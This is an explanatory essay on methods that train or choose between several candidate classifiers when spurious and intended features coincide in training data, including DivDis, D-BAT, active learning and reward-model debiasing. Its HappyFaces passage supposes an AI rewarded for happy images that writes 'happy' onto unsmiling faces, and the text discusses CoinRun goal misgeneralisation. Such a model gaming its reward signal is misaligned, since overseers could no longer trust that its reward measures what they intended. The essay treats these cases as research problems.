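The learner also has to find the red egg, which may be rare. If it has two candidate classifiers, it can run both on the whole stock, without any labels, and pick out the objects they classify differently, rather than wait for a red egg to turn up in a random sample.

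### DivDis: several heads on one network

Two networks trained separately on the same labels often learn the same feature, so training several doesn't guarantee disagreement. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes a method called DivDis, which trains the candidates to differ. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled examples from the place where the classifier will work, called the target data. The target data must contain conflict cases, but nobody has to know which examples those are.

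The candidates share one network, which turns an image into a list of numbers. Each candidate is a separate final layer, or head, that turns those numbers into a label. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

label error + *λ*₁ × mutual information + *λ*₂ × label-share penalty.

The first term makes every head fit the training labels. The second makes the heads' answers on the target data statistically independent, so that knowing one head's answer doesn't help predict another's. The third keeps the proportion of each label in each head's answers near the proportion the trainer expects. The trainer chooses *λ*₁ and *λ*₂, the weights on the second and third terms.

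Suppose the target data contain red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs in equal numbers, and the trainer expects half of them to be rubes. With two heads, the second and third terms have these values:

| First head | Second head | Mutual information | Label-share penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| colour | colour | 0.69 | 0 |
| colour | the reverse of colour | 0.69 | 0 |
| colour | always "rube" | 0 | 0.69 |
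| colour | shape | 0 | 0 |

The second row shows why Lee and colleagues use independence instead of rewarding disagreement. A head that reverses the first head's answers disagrees with it everywhere but still depends on colour. The third row shows why the label-share penalty can be necessary, since a head that gives every input the same answer is independent of every other head.

To choose a head, the program ranks the target examples by how much the heads' predictions differ and requests labels for the top few, usually 16. It keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

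Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on the photographs of birds pasted onto land or water. They removed every mismatched bird from the training data, so the background predicted the label perfectly. The scores below are for the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst.

| Method | Accuracy on the worst combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0% |
| Two heads or networks without the disagreement term, then choosing one | 36.0% |
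| Group DRO, which gives extra weight to the worst group in training | 47.1% |
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The comparison is unfair to Group DRO, which doesn't use the unlabelled target data and had no mismatched birds to give weight to. The second row is more informative, since it shows that choosing between two candidates hardly helps if both have learned the background. DivDis also did better with four labels from the target data than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

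On the images that join a handwritten digit to a car or truck, DivDis got over 75% of the vehicles right, while the other methods did no better than guessing. One well-chosen label was enough to pick the better head, whereas randomly chosen labels worked with a budget of 32. Lee and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how many random labels the choice can require. With *N* heads, a permitted failure rate of *δ*, and a gap of *Δ* between the error rates of the best head and the runner-up, it is

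2 × (ln 2*N* − ln *δ*) / *Δ*².

For colour and shape in the mixed stock above, this gives 36 labels at a failure rate of 5%, which is very cautious. If the supervisor makes no mistakes, five random objects already have a 97% chance of including a conflict case.

DivDis doesn't always score best. In photographs of celebrities where wavy hair always went with high cheekbones, it scored 67.1% on the worst combination of the two, compared with 71.9% for ordinary training and 83.7% for Group DRO. Ordinary training was probably using the hair already, so there was less to gain from a second candidate. On chest X-rays, where many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain in the picture, the improvement was small. The score for patients without a drain rose from 0.717 to 0.737, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

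### D-BAT: a second model that must disagree

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. They train one network normally, then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. If the two give the label "rube" probabilities of *p* and *q*, the penalty for agreeing is

−log(*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*).

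Suppose the first network classifies by colour and gives a red egg a 99% chance of being a rube. The penalty is 3.9 if the second network also gives it 99%, but only 0.02 if the second network gives it 1%.

"Agree to Disagree" proves that if the first network follows colour, and the unlabelled data contain every combination of colour and shape that was missing from training, then the best second network follows shape. On coloured digits, where colour matched the digit in training but not in the test, a network trained in the ordinary way scored 12.3% and the better of the two D-BAT networks scored 90.2%.

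The result depends on the unlabelled data. On the images of digits and vehicles, D-BAT scored 73.3% when the unlabelled images contained cars and trucks, but 58.0% when they contained frogs, cats and other things. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that a bad choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabelled photographs of the factory's stock come from a different camera, the second network can use the same colour rule as the first network on pictures from the first camera and reverse that rule on pictures from the second. It then fits every label and disagrees with the first network as required, without learning anything about shape.

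### Happy faces and a moving coin

Armstrong's company, Aligned AI, made a benchmark called HappyFaces for the same problem. As he described it on AXRP, smiling faces have the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling faces have "sad". If an AI system rewarded for happy images later became able to change the writing, it could put "happy" on an unsmiling face. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can detect that the word and the expression may not match, and produce a candidate classifier for each. Armstrong acknowledged that expecting two candidates is already a human judgement about which features matter.

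One reader asked what would stop someone from cropping the images so that one classifier saw only faces and the other only words. The reader agreed that this would be cheating on a benchmark, because it relies on a person's knowledge of what the features are, but pointed out that a company buying a safety system would want it to use everything engineers knew about the task.

The benchmark's makers replied that companies should employ such engineers. They intended HappyFaces as a toy version of a monitoring tool that would run on top of a model the engineers had trained and look for features that unexpectedly stopped occurring together after release. The reader accepted this reasonable answer. But the makers chose the word and the face themselves, so a good score on their benchmark would be only indirect evidence that a method can find a pair of features nobody expected.

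Aligned AI's best-known result concerns CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs through a level to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, getting the coin and going to the right-hand end earn the same rewards, and agents trained this way often run past the coin when it is moved. In "CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation" (2023), Armstrong and colleagues reported that their agent, ACE, solved this problem without any new reward information in the changed levels.

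That would be useful wherever nobody is available to answer questions. But the old rewards fitted both goals, getting the coin and reaching the end of the level, and the new levels gave no rewards, so the agent's preference for the coin must have come from its design. If someone had wanted the agent to reach the end of the level, the same old rewards would have been just as correct, and going for the coin would have been the mistake. DivDis leaves this kind of choice to a person.

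A later version of ACE for classifiers addresses a weakness of forcing candidates to differ. Suppose 90% of the factory's target data are ordinary objects and 10% are mixed. A colour head and a shape head then agree 90% of the time, and their mutual information is 0.37. DivDis can reduce this further only by making a head give strange answers about ordinary objects, and D-BAT penalises the second network for agreeing with the first about any unlabelled rube. In "ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement" (2025), Oliver Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues instead encourage confident disagreement on only part of the unlabelled data. They report that this matches or beats earlier methods on several tests where the features agree perfectly in training.

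### One pretrained model that chooses its own questions

A single classifier may be enough to generate useful questions for the trainer. In the linear example, where colour contributed 0.8 to the score and shape 0.2, an ordinary rube scored 1 and a red egg 0.6. The classifier labels both as rubes but is less confident about the egg, so selecting the object with the least confident label would produce a question about the egg. In the deep network, where colour contributed 0.993 and shape 0.007, the egg scores 0.986, so the classifier is almost as confident about it as about an ordinary rube.

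Choosing which examples to label in this way is a form of active learning. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) tested it on models already trained on a large general collection of images or text. They fine-tuned each model on a few labelled examples, asked for labels on the examples it was least confident about, and repeated the process. They compared this with training the same models on randomly chosen examples.

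| Task | Gain in accuracy over random choice (percentage points) | Labels random choice needed, relative to active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Land birds and water birds | 11 | 5 times as many |
| Animals in photographs from wildlife cameras | 9 | 1.8 times as many |
| Whether a photograph contains a person | 2 | 1.6 times as many |
| Star ratings of product reviews | 1 | 1.3 times as many |

In the bird photographs, 95% of the training examples had a background that matched the bird. The models selected photographs of mismatched birds for labeling far more often than chance would predict, although nobody had specified that backgrounds mattered. Accuracy on those birds rose by 25 points. The advantage of active learning shrank as mismatched birds became more common, which would be expected if active learning helps by finding them.

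Without pretraining, the same image networks gained nothing from active learning or did worse. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes features such as bird type and background easier to separate. A linear classifier reading a pretrained network's activations identified the combination of bird and background about 40% of the time, compared with 31% for an untrained network and 25% for guessing. That difference is modest but fits their explanation. *Plex* (2022), from another group, found a similar benefit of pretraining. Large pretrained models that chose their own examples needed about 20% to 30% fewer labels to match the best accuracy reached with randomly chosen examples.

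Pretraining helps only if it covered something similar to the task. On tissue samples and satellite photographs, which look very different from the pretraining images, active learning did no better than choosing examples at random, and sometimes did worse. However, DivDis did well on tissue samples from a new hospital, scoring 90.4% using 600,030 unlabelled images.

### Language models and reward models

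Yoonho Lee, Chelsea Finn and colleagues applied the idea to reward models in "Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting" (2024). They train one network with many heads, all fitted to the same preference data. For a new user or task, they give more weight to the heads that agree with a few new choices. With five pairs of answers from each new source of preferences, the method beat the best previous reward model of the same size. Keeping several heads is particularly useful here because two users may have meant different ones.

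Choosing a candidate is harder when people can't label the difficult cases. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests methods for getting a language model to judge statements in that situation. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only from a much easier task, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger.

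One test used statements from a fact-checking website that varied in whether they were true and whether they leaned left or right. Every method's answers matched the political labels better than the truth labels when the question was about politics, and nearly every method's answers still did when the question was about truth. In another test, the model had to recognise correct solutions to mathematics problems. Adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points, while extra punctuation or a change of tense usually made much less difference.

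Canavan and colleagues hoped that if the most salient feature was the wrong one, another classifier would have found the right one. They combined up to 256 linear classifiers of the model's activations, weighting them by agreement with the group or by success on the easy task. This was the only approach that sometimes avoided the political labels, but it wasn't reliable. A group vote usually favors the feature that most of the classifiers use. DivDis avoids this by using outside answers for the cases where the classifiers disagree, which requires someone who can provide them.

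Two other methods for reward models use something other than a supervisor's answer. In one, from *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), a language model lists the qualities that make a response good. The training data then include pairs of responses that differ in one of those qualities, and pairs that differ only in other ways, which count as ties. This raised average accuracy by up to 5.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and nobody had to list the unwanted features. The method works as long as the qualities the language model lists are the ones the trainer wants, which is more likely when the trainer wants correct reasoning than when one particular factory is interested in palladium.

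In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume a mathematical model of how intended and unwanted factors produce the text, and prove that the intended factors can be recovered from the data if that model is correct. In the strict factory, swapping the roles of colour and shape leaves every label unchanged, so any method that prefers one without asking which was meant must rely on an assumption of this kind.

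### Useless questions and missing candidates

Most possible disagreements between classifiers are uninteresting. If a candidate classifies by colour with one arbitrary exception, an answer about that exception removes it and leaves thousands of others. Narrowing 1,000 candidates to one takes 999 questions if each removes a single candidate, but only ten if each halves the number remaining.

Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* describes a hypothetical system whose programmers want it to recognise people. It spends its second week of questions on differences in elevation, and asks whether brains are necessary only after the programmers have lost interest. It is obvious to people that brains matter more than mountains, but this may not be obvious to the system. DivDis reduces the problem by using few heads and considering only disagreements that occur in the target data, but the trainer then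 has to guess how many heads to use.

Lee and colleagues tried four heads on images made of four smaller pictures, each of which predicted the label in training. They reported the best head for each kind of picture.

| Picture | Best of four heads | Upper limit for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digit | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| House number | 75.1% | 89.7% |
| Item of clothing | 66.1% | 77.4% |
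| Small colour photograph | 53.4% | 68.7% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the heads barely learned to use the photograph. If the trainer had meant the photograph, even the right question and answer would have left no good candidate to choose. The trainer can at least detect this, because every head's predictions will not match many of the answers, and can then fix it by training on the conflict cases themselves.

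A problem with the supervisor's answers is harder to detect. They reveal only the feature she uses, so the colour head can get a perfect score even if the manager wanted something else. Showing the manager what each candidate does would be better than collecting more labels from the supervisor. Given a red egg, the learner could explain that one classifier would call it a rube because of its colour and the other would call it a blegg because of its shape, then ask which is right for the business. This works only for features that someone can explain in terms the manager understands, and people can't sort by some features even when they know what to look for.

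The unlabelled data may also contain no conflict cases. If the factory has never received a red egg, DivDis can't separate colour from shape, and active learning can't request a label for one. A designer could generate a picture of a red egg, since colour and shape are easy to draw. But pictures don't help with the metal inside before the factory has a scanner. Every candidate gives identical-looking cubes the same label, so all of them can label a cube "rube" and be wrong about its metal.
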